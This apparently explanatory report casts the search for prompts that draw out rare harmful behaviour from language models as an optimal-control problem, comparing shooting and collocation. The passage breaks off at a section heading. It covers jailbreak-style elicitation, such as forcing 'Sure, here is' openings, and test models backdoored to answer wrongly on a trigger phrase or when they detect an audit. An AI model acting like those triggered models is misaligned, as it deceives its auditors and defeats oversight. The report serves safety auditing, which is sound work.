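# Eliciting Language Model Behaviours as a Trajectory Optimization Problem

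## The problem of finding prompts that reveal rare behaviours

Eliciting a behaviour from a language model means finding an input that makes the model show it. Auditors, who test models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, do this to learn what a model might do that ordinary testing would miss, such as giving instructions for a weapon, asserting a popular falsehood, or leaving a security hole in a program. The auditor gives an input to the model being tested, called the target model. A fixed rule or a second model then scores how strongly the target model's response shows the behaviour.

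Engineers face a similar task when they look for thruster firings that will bring a spacecraft into a given orbit. They choose the firings, the laws of motion determine the spacecraft's path, and a computer searches for firings that produce the desired orbit. The mathematics of such problems is called optimal control, and the part that deals with computing whole paths is called trajectory optimization. A language model also moves step by step from an input to an outcome, so the methods of control offer a way to sort and compare the searches that auditors run. Most of the researchers who built those searches do not describe them in control terms. The correspondence is an interpretation of their work, and it fits some methods better than others.

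### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. English words often take one token each, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. In another of their examples, a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word and 0.33 to "the".

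To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" then has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This process is autoregressive, meaning that each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The text a user supplies at the start is the prompt, and one response or conversation generated from a given input is a rollout. Two rollouts from the same prompt can differ because tokens are drawn at random, but they are identical under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token.

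Between the text and the probabilities lie the layers. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, each token passes through a column of stacked blocks, from 12 to 96 or more of them by the count that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of the textbook. At every layer the model holds one vector for each token, a long list of numbers that makes up the token's hidden state. A layer updates this vector by adding two things to it. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network works on the vector by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

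$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward network. After the last layer $L$, the model turns the hidden state of the latest token into probabilities:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)).$$

Here LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The same text always produces the same hidden states, and the only random step is sampling the next token.

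### A definition of elicitation

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, define the problem with three ingredients: a model $\pi$, a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of allowed prompts, and a utility function $U$ that assigns a number to every possible continuation. For a prompt $z$, the objective is the average utility of the continuations $Y$ that the model generates from it,

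$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(Y)],$$

and the elicitation problem is to find the prompt in $\mathcal{Z}$ with the highest $J$. The utility serves as a behaviour score. If it equals 1 when a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, then $J(z)$ is simply the probability that a rollout from $z$ shows it. Baker and colleagues work with small transformers trained on synthetic sequences, but the definition applies to any model that generates text a token at a time.

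If $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every string of a given length, the search space is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, most of them gibberish that no user would type. Restricting $\mathcal{Z}$ to text that a user might plausibly write makes a success more meaningful, but nobody has an exact rule for which strings qualify.

The choice of $U$ matters as much. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025), which trains one model to write prompts for another, distinguishes string elicitation from rubric elicitation. In string elicitation, the auditor fixes an exact response $y$ in advance and looks for the prompt $x$ that maximizes $p_m(y \mid x)$, the probability of that response under the target model $m$. An auditor who can see token probabilities can compute this number without generating anything, by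 feeding in the prompt followed by the desired response and multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. The scores are informative even for prompts that almost never produce the response, since a prompt that gives it one chance in a billion still ranks above one that gives it one chance in a trillion.

Few failures worth finding consist of one exact sentence. To get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, Li and colleagues follow earlier work and try to make it begin its response with an opening such as "Sure, here is". A model can produce that opening and then say nothing harmful, so they also use a judge model to check what follows.

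Rubric elicitation replaces the exact string with a written criterion. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the criterion is whether the response supports the common belief that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen. The score is the log-probability that a verifier model, given the response, answers "yes". Any number of differently worded responses can pass. However, the auditor must now run the target model on each candidate prompt to get a response to score, and must trust the verifier. Li and colleagues also depart slightly from Baker and colleagues' definition by scoring only the greedy response, which may never show a behaviour that appears in 1% of random rollouts.

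Under either kind of target, the best-scoring prompt can be useless. The words "over the lazy dog" follow naturally from "The quick brown fox jumps", but they also follow from an instruction to repeat them, and from that prompt the auditor learns only that the model repeats things on request. Li and colleagues therefore reward variety among the prompts they find, as well as fluency, which is how probable a text is under a language model. Fluency is only a rough proxy for whether a person might write the text, and it doesn't rule out prompts that ask for repetition, since those are fluent too.

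### Why ordinary testing misses rare behaviour

Suppose a model behaves badly in one conversation out of a million. An auditor runs 10,000 test conversations drawn from the same mix as real use. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

so the test comes back clean 99 times out of 100. For the deployed model, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the matching formula, in which the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure probability. Over a billion conversations that comes to 1,000 failures.

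A billion conversations is not many for a popular product. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If the average conversation had ten messages, that would be a billion conversations every four days. The audience has since grown, and OpenAI put its active users at more than a billion in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

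More testing helps slowly, since an auditor needs about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure even once. If 10,000 conversations produce no failures, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that would still mean nearly 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The stress-testing experiments mentioned above included an analysis of 9,000 responses per model, 100 for each of 90 prompts. This is a large sample for a benchmark, but it has at most a 9% chance of catching a failure with an average rate of one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ as too small for plain sampling to be practical. It adds that a shift in how people use a model, including deliberate attempts to break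 it, can make such failures much more common than they were in testing.

An overall failure rate of one in a million can arise in very different ways. If every prompt carries the same tiny risk, searching over prompts helps little, because none is much worse than another. If instead almost every prompt is safe and one in a million triggers the failure nearly every time, a single well-chosen prompt can expose a failure that a million random ones could miss. Because that prompt works reliably, the auditor can use it to study the failure and the developer can use it to test a repair. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) assigns each prompt its own failure probability and hypothesizes that these probabilities follow a pattern across prompts. If they do, a few quick trials of each prompt can indicate which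 ones are worth sampling more.

Some researchers still use sampling but make it more efficient. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) describes a method that pauses partly written responses, uses the model's internal representations to judge which seem most likely to end in the target event, and spends more of the sampling budget on those. The method estimates how often a failure happens, but an auditor doing elicitation wants an input that causes the failure and doesn't need to know the rate.

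### Bad contexts

A coding assistant might write sound code in every test but insert a vulnerability in some related situation that no tester has tried. An auditor wants to find the text of that situation. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this problem "eliciting bad contexts". In its May 2025 research agenda, the team treats it as one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The team sees two practical advantages in separating the problem out. People who study the insides of networks get a goal much less ambitious than decoding a whole network, and people who work on supervising capable AI systems can carry on with their own part, assuming that someone will solve this one.

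Bad contexts are surprisingly hard to find, even with a fast computer, given how easy they are to recognise. The auditor only has to run the model on a candidate and read the output. This requires no theory of the model's inner workings and no agreement about its true goals.

Checking how a model responds to a prompt takes one rollout, but finding a prompt that produces a given response means searching a space too large to list. Such a search needs some sign that it is getting closer, and the model's text output may give none. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes test problems in which models have been trained to do something odd when a trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. One model answers science questions wrongly if the prompt contains the phrase "lovely blooming flower". Another does so if a system log indicates that the model is under audit. If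 the training worked perfectly, 10,000 wrong guesses at the phrase would all produce ordinary correct answers, and nothing in those answers would show that a guess about flowers was closer than a guess about tax law.

The auditor could also ask the model when it would misbehave, but a deceptive model's answer would be unreliable. Even an honest model may be unable to list such situations, since the bad decision might arise only from its reasoning in the moment. Researchers also disagree about whether jailbreaks, prompts built to defeat a model's safety training, should count as bad contexts.

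### What auditors can see and change

How much guidance a search can get depends on the access that the developer allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses much the same labels, though it counts a view of the model's written reasoning as grey-box where Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box. For someone searching for prompts, the practical differences are these:

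| The auditor has | Usual label | What a search can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Responses as text | Black-box | Try a prompt, score the response, keep the prompts that do best |
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Score an exact target response without waiting for it to appear |
| Activations and gradients | Grey-box for a partial view of activations, white-box for full access | Check whether an internal feature responds, and estimate which changes to the prompt would raise the score |
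| Weights | White-box | Run a private copy, alter its hidden states during a run, or retrain it |

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs, including its hidden states. A gradient measures how the score would change with a small change in each of those numbers or in each number in the input. Gradients can distinguish two prompts that yield the same harmless text, because one may bring the network closer to the behaviour than the other.

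Outside auditors often get only the access listed in the top row of the table, and only briefly. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo, an outside evaluation group, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that sampling cannot cover the input space efficiently, so black-box results depend on which elicitation technique the evaluator used. Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving more access, since output probabilities alone can reveal something about a model's architecture. But a developer can run some grey-box and white-box tools on its own servers, which lets auditors use them without holding the weights.

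Deeper access also makes it easier to find something other than a real failure. An auditor who can alter hidden states may push them until the behaviour appears, which shows that the network can produce it but not that any text would bring the network to that state. Even a search restricted to real tokens can give misleading results. In one of Graham and colleagues' tasks, a story describes a politician's healthcare plan, and the search may rewrite one sentence so that economists find the plan "rash". A gradient-guided search produced a sentence no one would write, filled with shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more probable as a skin condition rather than as a criticism of the plan.

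A failure is real only if the prompt consists of actual tokens in an order that could plausibly occur in use. Those tokens must also produce the hidden states in the deployed model, with its weights unchanged, and the model must generate the response from those states. A search that meets all these conditions at every step may have almost nothing to guide it. Temporarily relaxing one of them can provide guidance, but risks leading the search to a result that no prompt can produce. This leaves open which conditions a search can relax and still end at a real failure.

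## Shooting and collocation in optimal control

Engineers who plan motions for robots and spacecraft often use collocation, in which the search can try plans that break the laws of motion as long as the finished plan obeys them. In shooting, the main alternative, every plan the search tries obeys those laws.

### One problem, three ways to pose it

A system has a state $x_t$ at each step $t$, which is a list of numbers such as a spacecraft's position and velocity. The engineer chooses a control $u_t$ at each step, such as the thrust of the engines, and the dynamics $f$ give the next state. Starting from a fixed state $x_0$, the problem is to choose controls $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ that minimize a total cost:

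$$\min \; J = \Phi(x_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell(x_t, u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

The term $\ell$ penalizes each step, for example for the fuel it uses, and $\Phi$ penalizes ending in the wrong place. The sequence of states is the trajectory. Many problems add further constraints, such as avoiding an obstacle.

The engineer can't solve the steps one at a time, because each control affects every later state, and a good early move may look bad. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of swinging a pendulum upright with a weak motor. The pendulum may first have to move away from upright to build up the energy to get there.

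In single shooting, the controls are the only optimization variables. The solver starts with a guessed sequence of controls, runs the dynamics forward from $x_0$ to get the states, computes the cost, adjusts the controls and repeats. Every candidate trajectory therefore satisfies the dynamics exactly. Constraints on the states are harder to handle, because the solver can change a state only by changing the controls that led to it.

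If $f$ is differentiable, one backward pass gives the gradient for all the controls. The program works back from the last step with a vector $\lambda_t$, which measures how the remaining cost would respond to a small change in $x_t$:

$$\lambda_T = \nabla\Phi(x_T), \qquad \lambda_t = \nabla_x \ell_t + A_t^\top \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_{u_t} J = \nabla_u \ell_t + B_t^\top \lambda_{t+1}.$$

Here $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state and the control. The same calculation, called backpropagation, is used to train neural networks. Each backward step multiplies by another $A_t$, so over a long trajectory the product can become very large or shrink to almost zero.

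Direct transcription treats the states as variables too. The program proposes all the states and all the controls, and the dynamics become constraints that tie them together. The mismatch at each step is the defect,

$$d_t = x_{t+1} - f(x_t, u_t),$$

and a valid plan has every defect equal to zero. No run from start to finish is necessary. Each defect takes one application of $f$, so a computer can evaluate them all at the same time. Keeping a state away from a wall is now a direct condition on a variable. In exchange, the problem is much larger. For a drone with 12 state numbers and four controls, a plan of 100 steps has 400 variables under single shooting. Under direct transcription it has 1,600 variables and 1,200 equations to satisfy.

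Multiple shooting is a compromise that cuts the trajectory into segments. The variables are the controls and the state $z_s$ at the start of each segment. The program runs the dynamics forward within each segment, and constraints require the end of one to meet the start of the next:

$$z_{s+1} - \Psi_s(z_s, U_s) = 0,$$

where $\Psi_s$ is the endpoint that the run reaches from $z_s$ under that segment's controls $U_s$. With one segment this is single shooting, and with one step per segment it is essentially direct transcription.

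| Method | Variables | What runs forward | Where the dynamics enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shooting | Controls | The whole trajectory | In every run, exactly |
| Multiple shooting | Controls and each segment's starting state | Each segment separately | Exactly within segments, as constraints where they join |
| Direct transcription | Controls and all states | Single steps only | As a constraint at every step |

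Strictly speaking, collocation is a technique for systems that move continuously. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) describes a common version that represents the state between two time points as a cubic curve. The proposed states at the two points fix the ends of the curve, and the dynamics fix its slopes there. A further constraint makes the slope at the midpoint match the dynamics. Many writers use the word more loosely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) applies "direct collocation" even to a scheme that advances the state in straight-line steps. In this broad sense, collocation is any method that optimizes states and controls together. Only the broad sense can apply to a language model, because it moves from token to token with no curve in between.

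If two methods use the same $f$ and the same cost, they have the same solutions, because once every defect is zero, the proposed states are exactly the ones a forward run would produce. The methods differ in the candidates they try before reaching a solution.

### A ten-step example

Take a system with a single number as its state, which doubles at every step before the control is added: $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$. After ten steps,

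$$x_{10} = 1024\,x_0 + 512\,u_0 + 256\,u_1 + \dots + 2\,u_8 + u_9.$$

The final state is 512 times as sensitive to the first control as to the last. Under collocation, each constraint $x_{t+1} - 2x_t - u_t = 0$ links only three neighbouring variables, and no coefficient is larger than 2. Multiple shooting with two segments of five steps comes in between, with sensitivities of up to 32.

These factors determine how large a step a gradient search can safely take. Suppose the cost is the squared distance between $x_{10}$ and a target. Under single shooting, the cost has a curvature of 699,050 in its steepest direction, and plain gradient descent diverges unless its step size is below about three millionths. A single step of the right size still reaches the target. But if the cost also includes the squared controls, to penalize fuel use, the curvature is about 700,000 in one direction and 2 in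 all the others. Steps small enough to be safe in the steep direction then make almost no progress in the others.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat et al., 2026) proves a general version for linear dynamics $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$. If the dynamics stretch some direction by a factor $|\lambda| > 1$ at each step, and the controls can push in that direction, the curvature under shooting grows at least in proportion to $|\lambda|^{2(T-1)}$. When the states are free and the cost is the sum of squared defects, the curvature stays below $6(1 + \|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2)$ however long the trajectory, a bound of 36 for the doubling system.

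Collocation moves the difficulty into the constraints, though, and these can still be hard to satisfy. Suppose the system starts at 1 and should end at 0. With every control at zero, a forward run ends at 1,024. A collocation search can start instead from a straight line of states (1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0). With the controls at zero, the largest defect in this guess is only 1.1. Setting each control equal to its defect removes all the defects at once and completes the plan.

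That worked because the controls could be as large as necessary. If each control must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, no plan can reach 0, since even with every control at −0.5 the system ends at 512.5. Yet the straight line of states still looks almost right. If the program keeps those states and sets each control as close as it can to the value they require, six of the ten defects remain and the largest is 0.6. The plan's final state is exactly 0, but running the same controls forward takes the system to 513.6.

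The gap is a weighted sum of the leftover defects, in which the first defect has 512 times the weight of the last. A tolerance that seems strict may therefore be far too loose for an early step. A low cost alone also doesn't show that a plan will work.

### Driving the defects to zero

The simplest way to enforce the dynamics is a penalty. The program adds the squared defects to the cost with a weight $\eta$ and minimizes

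$$J + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_t \|d_t\|^2.$$

At any finite weight $\eta$, the minimum can have a small nonzero defect if that lowers the rest of the cost. For example, if there is one defect $d$ and the rest of the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)^2$, the minimum is at $d = 1/(1+\eta)$. A weight of 9 leaves a defect of 0.1, and reducing it to 0.001 requires a weight of 999. Very large weights bring back the uneven curvature that made shooting slow.

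The augmented Lagrangian method avoids some of this by adding a second term, $\nu_t^\top d_t$, where $\nu_t$ is a vector called a multiplier. The program minimizes the combined cost with the multipliers fixed, updates them by the rule

$$\nu_t \leftarrow \nu_t + \eta\, d_t,$$

and minimizes again. A defect that persists from round to round keeps adding to its multiplier, so tolerating it becomes steadily more expensive. In the one-defect example, with the weight held at 9 and the multiplier starting at zero, successive rounds leave defects of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Lee recommends raising the weight only when the constraint violations stop shrinking fast enough.

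With either method, if the weight or the multipliers start small, the search can first find low-cost trajectories, even ones that violate the dynamics, and correct the violations afterwards. Engineers also make the search easier through what Lee calls continuation. They first solve a simpler problem, such as one with a shorter trajectory or a nearer target, and gradually change it into the real one.

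An impossible first guess is useful because people often know roughly what the states should look like without knowing which controls would produce them. A planner for a robot arm can start from a smooth path between the arm's current position and the desired one. Single shooting cannot use such a path directly, because its guesses consist only of controls. In the pendulum problem, a guess of zero controls leaves the pendulum hanging still, where the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to swing.

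However, Gammelli and colleagues note that collocation's larger problem takes more computation and is more sensitive to the starting guess. Collocation can also get stuck. Psenka and colleagues show a plan that runs through a barrier, leaving a defect at the crossing. No small change to the states or actions reduces the defect, so the search stops at a plan the system cannot carry out. Shooting can get stuck too, but its candidate is still a trajectory the system would follow. Shooting also works with a simulator that only accepts controls and returns states, even if its internal workings are hidden.

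### Collocation with learned dynamics

Most work on collocation has assumed that the equations of motion are known. Researchers have no such equations for the images from a robot's camera, but they can train a neural network, called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and action. The states are usually latent vectors, compact lists of numbers that the network computes from images. A world model is differentiable, so both shooting and collocation can use its gradients.

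Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced LatCo in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*. LatCo optimizes latent states and actions together, and they believed it was the first method to scale collocation to camera images. Earlier attempts with learned networks had used simple dynamics or states described by a few numbers. LatCo's multipliers start small, so early plans can include a stick flying through the air unsupported. Over about 100 optimization steps, the multipliers grow and turn such a plan into one that is possible under the model.

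The main tests were seven simulated robot-arm tasks in which the robot earned a reward only on completing the task. LatCo was compared with three shooting planners that used the same model architecture. Two of them, PlaNet and MPPI, try many random action sequences and concentrate on the good ones, while the third follows gradients. LatCo succeeded in 91% of attempts at reaching a target and 55% of attempts at pressing a button, compared with 20% and 13% for PlaNet, the best shooting planner. In a harder task, which required picking up a stick and pushing a thermos with it, LatCo succeeded 37% of the time, with wide variation between runs, and no shooting planner did better than 1%. All the planners needed recorded examples to get started on that task.

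LatCo's advantage largely disappeared when the reward rose gradually as the robot did better. On three standard tasks with such rewards, a shooting planner beat LatCo on two, and LatCo came first on the third. With a gradual reward, shooting can improve its trajectory from the start, so there is less to gain from first planning a success that violates the dynamics.

Rybkin and colleagues also tested the effect of this relaxation. When they started the multipliers at large values, so that plans had to nearly obey the dynamics throughout optimization, the success rate at pressing the button fell from 55% to 38%. This was still well above PlaNet's 13%, so being free to violate the dynamics early on explains only part of the gain.

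Random dynamics are also a problem, because a single planned state cannot represent several possible outcomes. In a small lottery task, one goal always gave a reward of 1, and the other gave 20 65% of the time and −40 otherwise, for an average of −1. The standard version of LatCo, which plans for the average next state, visited the two goals about equally often. A version that planned a probability distribution over states learned to prefer the safe goal.

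#### Brittle gradients and GRASP

In 2026, Psenka and colleagues applied LatCo to a different kind of world model, whose states came from a large pretrained vision network, and it performed much worse. Their hardest task, Push-T, was to push a T-shaped block into a target position. They traced the poor performance to the gradients with respect to the states.

When the state is far from the goal and the action is zero, the model should predict little change. Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny change to the state, in the direction given by the gradient, made the model predict that the next state would be the goal. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since an imperceptible change to a picture can make them mislabel it. In a collocation search, such a change to a state can remove a large defect at one step while adding almost nothing to the defect before it. The search can then easily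 lower its score without finding actions that move the block.

A natural response would be a score that never uses these gradients. Psenka and colleagues prove that this can't fully work: a differentiable score that ignores the model's state gradients cannot have exactly the valid plans as its minima. Their planner, called GRASP, drops the gradients anyway and compensates in other ways. It minimizes

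$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|F(\bar{s}_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\|^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|F(\bar{s}_t, a_t) - g\|^2,$$

where $F$ is the world model, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the states and actions, and $g$ is the goal. The bar marks a stop-gradient, which means that the program uses the state's value but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The search can change an action to improve a prediction, and can pull the next state towards that prediction. It can't nudge a state in order to fool the model.

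With the first sum alone, plans drift towards whatever the current actions would produce, whether or not that leads to the goal. The second sum therefore pulls every prediction towards the goal. This makes the search greedy, which is a problem when the block must first move away from its target. GRASP adds random noise to the states to widen the search. It also periodically runs the actions forward from the true starting state and improves them by ordinary gradient shooting.

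Psenka and colleagues ran 500 trials of Push-T at each planning length. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a shooting planner that samples action sequences and then samples again near the best ones.

| Planner | Success at 40 steps | At 50 steps | At 80 steps | Median time at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 59.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% | 15 seconds |
| CEM | 61.4% | 30.2% | 2.8% | 96 seconds |
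| Gradient shooting | 51.0% | 37.6% | 6.4% | 76 seconds |
| LatCo | 15.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 1,115 seconds |

The times cover successful trials only. GRASP led on the longer plans, but at 20 steps CEM was ahead by 96.0% to 89.2%. All the success rates measure how well each planner searched inside the world model, and a plan that succeeded there might still fail with a real block.

At 40 steps, GRASP's success rate fell from 59.0% to 54.8% without the noise, to 46.6% with the state gradients restored, and to 1.6% without the periodic shooting. So GRASP depends on both methods. The relaxed search supplies rough plans, and shooting makes them precise. Gradient shooting with added noise reached 55.8% at the same length, which is within sampling error of GRASP. GRASP's speed and its results on longer plans are therefore stronger reasons to relax the dynamics than its success rate at 40 steps.

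#### Starting from an impossible video

A video generator can supply a detailed first guess for collocation. Given images of the current scene and the goal, it fills in the frames between them, though objects may change shape or jump. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (Ziakas, Bar and Russo, 2026) converts these frames into latent states and starts a collocation search from them. An augmented Lagrangian with a rising penalty weight enforces the world model's dynamics, while another term in the objective keeps the states similar to the video.

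The tests used 50 simulated episodes per setting. The robot carried out part of each plan, observed the result and planned again. On 25-step Push-T episodes, the method succeeded 80% of the time with a video generator adapted using 100 demonstrations. CEM succeeded 74% of the time, a difference of only three episodes, but took 277 seconds per episode, compared with 86 for the method. On 80-step episodes, both succeeded 6% of the time. The method's clearest gain in success over CEM was on a 50-step navigation task, where it succeeded 90% of the time and CEM 74%.

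The results depended heavily on the quality of the starting guess. On the 25-step Push-T episodes, the search succeeded 68% of the time with no video. Starting the same search from videos of an expert doing the task raised success to 98%, and success was still 82% when every ten neighbouring frames of those videos were averaged, which badly blurs the motion. With videos from the unmodified generator, success was only 56%. A starting guess that breaks the laws of motion can still help, but one that shows the wrong objects or events can steer the search away from a solution it would otherwise have found.

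Ziakas and colleagues also tried fixing the states to those in the adapted generator's video and searching only for actions to connect them. In that set of runs, success fell from 82% to 12%. They conclude that the video's states violate the world model's dynamics and cannot serve directly as waypoints, so the search must be free to depart from them. The program can then optionally sample action sequences close to the collocated plan, run each one forward through the world model and keep the one that ends nearest the goal.

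## Language model elicitation written as a control problem

To write elicitation as a control problem, an auditor must define the state, the variables the search can choose, the rule that updates the state, and a measure of violations of that rule. For a language model, the auditor can do this in three ways, because a step can be one token of output, one turn of conversation, or one layer of the computation that produces a token.

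*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) appears to contain the closest published mapping. It describes a generative model as nested dynamical systems, each with its own state and transition rule. Its generation, interaction and depth axes correspond to tokens, turns and layers. The paper covers how to design models and keep them within bounds, but not collocation or the search for failures.

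Other work uses control vocabulary for parts of the problem. *Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (2025) summarizes work by Luo and colleagues that treats several rounds of prompting as optimal control. Each round revises the prompt in light of the last response, which is a form of shooting. *An Optimal Control Approach To Transformer Training* (2026) applies the theory to training, so it searches over the network rather than the prompt. No published work appears to extend the mapping to compare shooting and collocation for prompt search. The defects defined below, and the reading of existing methods as loosened versions of one problem, are therefore this report's interpretation.

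### From token to token

Along tokens, the state is the text so far, $s_t$. The rule for extending it comes from Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*:

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s_t + u_t & \text{if the user supplies a token } u_t, \\ s_t + y', \quad y' \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $+$ means joining to the end. In a single question and answer, the user supplies every token of the prompt $x$, and the model then draws the response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The prompt is the control, and the model's token probabilities are the dynamics.

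A complete state must contain everything in the past that affects the future. The text so far meets this requirement, though it grows with every step. The hidden state of the latest token has a more convenient fixed size, and *ControlJEPA* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the state in a training method, writing each hidden state as a function of the previous one and the new token. But it is not a complete state, because attention also uses the earlier tokens. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that standard attention has no equivalent step-by-step rule with a state of fixed, finite size.

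Now suppose the search proposes a response instead of drawing one from the model. A spacecraft's defect is a difference between two states, but subtracting one token from another means nothing, and the model gives a probability for every token instead of a single successor. The natural substitute is the improbability of the proposed text:

$$D(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

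with natural logarithms here and throughout. This is closer to the engineers' defect than it looks. If a robot's next state were $f(x_t, u_t)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log-density of a proposed next state would be $\|d_t\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. A penalty on squared defects is then a penalty on improbability.

Each of the $T$ terms of $D$ takes the earlier tokens as given, so a program can compute them all at once, as direct transcription does with its defects. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the same technique in training, known as teacher forcing, which replaces the model's output with the correct text at each step. In control terms, this resets the state at every step. It also avoids a problem with shooting, where no ordinary gradient passes through the random draw of a token. Holding the response fixed removes the draw, so a program can compute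 how $D$ would change with the numbers that represent the prompt.

The separate terms show which tokens make a response hard to elicit. For example, if the tokens in a four-token response have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the defect is about 11.8, and the first token accounts for 11.5 of it. A model that almost never starts to comply with a harmful request may readily continue once it has started.

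However, $D$ has no useful zero. If a model's tokens average one unit of improbability each, a perfectly ordinary 200-token answer has a defect of about 200. A divergence between distributions corrects for this. Let $q$ be the distribution from which the proposed responses come, such as the output of an altered copy of the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\,[\log q(Y) - \log p(Y \mid x)],$$

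is zero when $q$ matches the target model's own distribution and positive otherwise. If $q$ puts all its weight on one response, the divergence reduces to $-\log p(y \mid x)$.

The divergence from the model also gives a precise measure of how rare a behaviour is. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a response to $x$ shows the behaviour. Among all distributions that produce only responses showing it, the smallest possible divergence from the model is $-\log P(x)$. The model's own distribution, conditioned on the response showing the behaviour, achieves this minimum. So the rarer a behaviour is under a prompt, the more the token dynamics must change to make it certain.

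### Two prompts

Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability one in 1,000,000 under prompt A and one in 1,000 under prompt B. An auditor who wants to know which prompt is better runs each 100 times. The chance that B shows nothing is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.905,$$

and A almost certainly shows nothing either. About nine times out of ten, then, the test ends in a tie at zero, although B is 1,000 times as likely to cause the behaviour. The auditor would need about 3,000 rollouts of B for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

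An auditor with access to log-probabilities can distinguish the prompts immediately, since $-\log P$ is 13.8 for A and 6.9 for B. This access matters even more when a search improves a prompt in small steps. Ten edits that each double the probability would turn a prompt as weak as A into one as strong as B. Each edit lowers the defect by 0.69, which the auditor can see from the probabilities. An auditor who only sampled 100 rollouts per edit would usually see no progress, even in the last few steps.

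An auditor can calculate $P(x)$ this way only when the behaviour is one exact string. If many wordings show the behaviour, the probability of any one of them is only a lower bound on $P(x)$, and comparing prompts by that bound can reverse their order. Suppose the auditor picks a wording that makes up half of the bad responses under prompt A but only one in 10,000 of those under prompt B, and that its probability is 5 in 10 million under A and 1 in 10 million under B. The auditor would score A five times higher than B, although B is actually 1,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour.

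One remedy is to let the response vary along with the prompt, so that each prompt competes with a wording that suits it. With $U$ as the behaviour score and $\eta$ as the penalty weight, the two ways of posing the search are

$$\text{shooting:} \;\; \max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[U(Y)], \qquad \text{collocation:} \;\; \max_{x,\,y} \; U(y) + \eta \log p(y \mid x).$$

Collocation can start with a high-scoring response and then search for a prompt that makes that response likely, whereas shooting relies on the model to produce a high-scoring response.

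### From turn to turn

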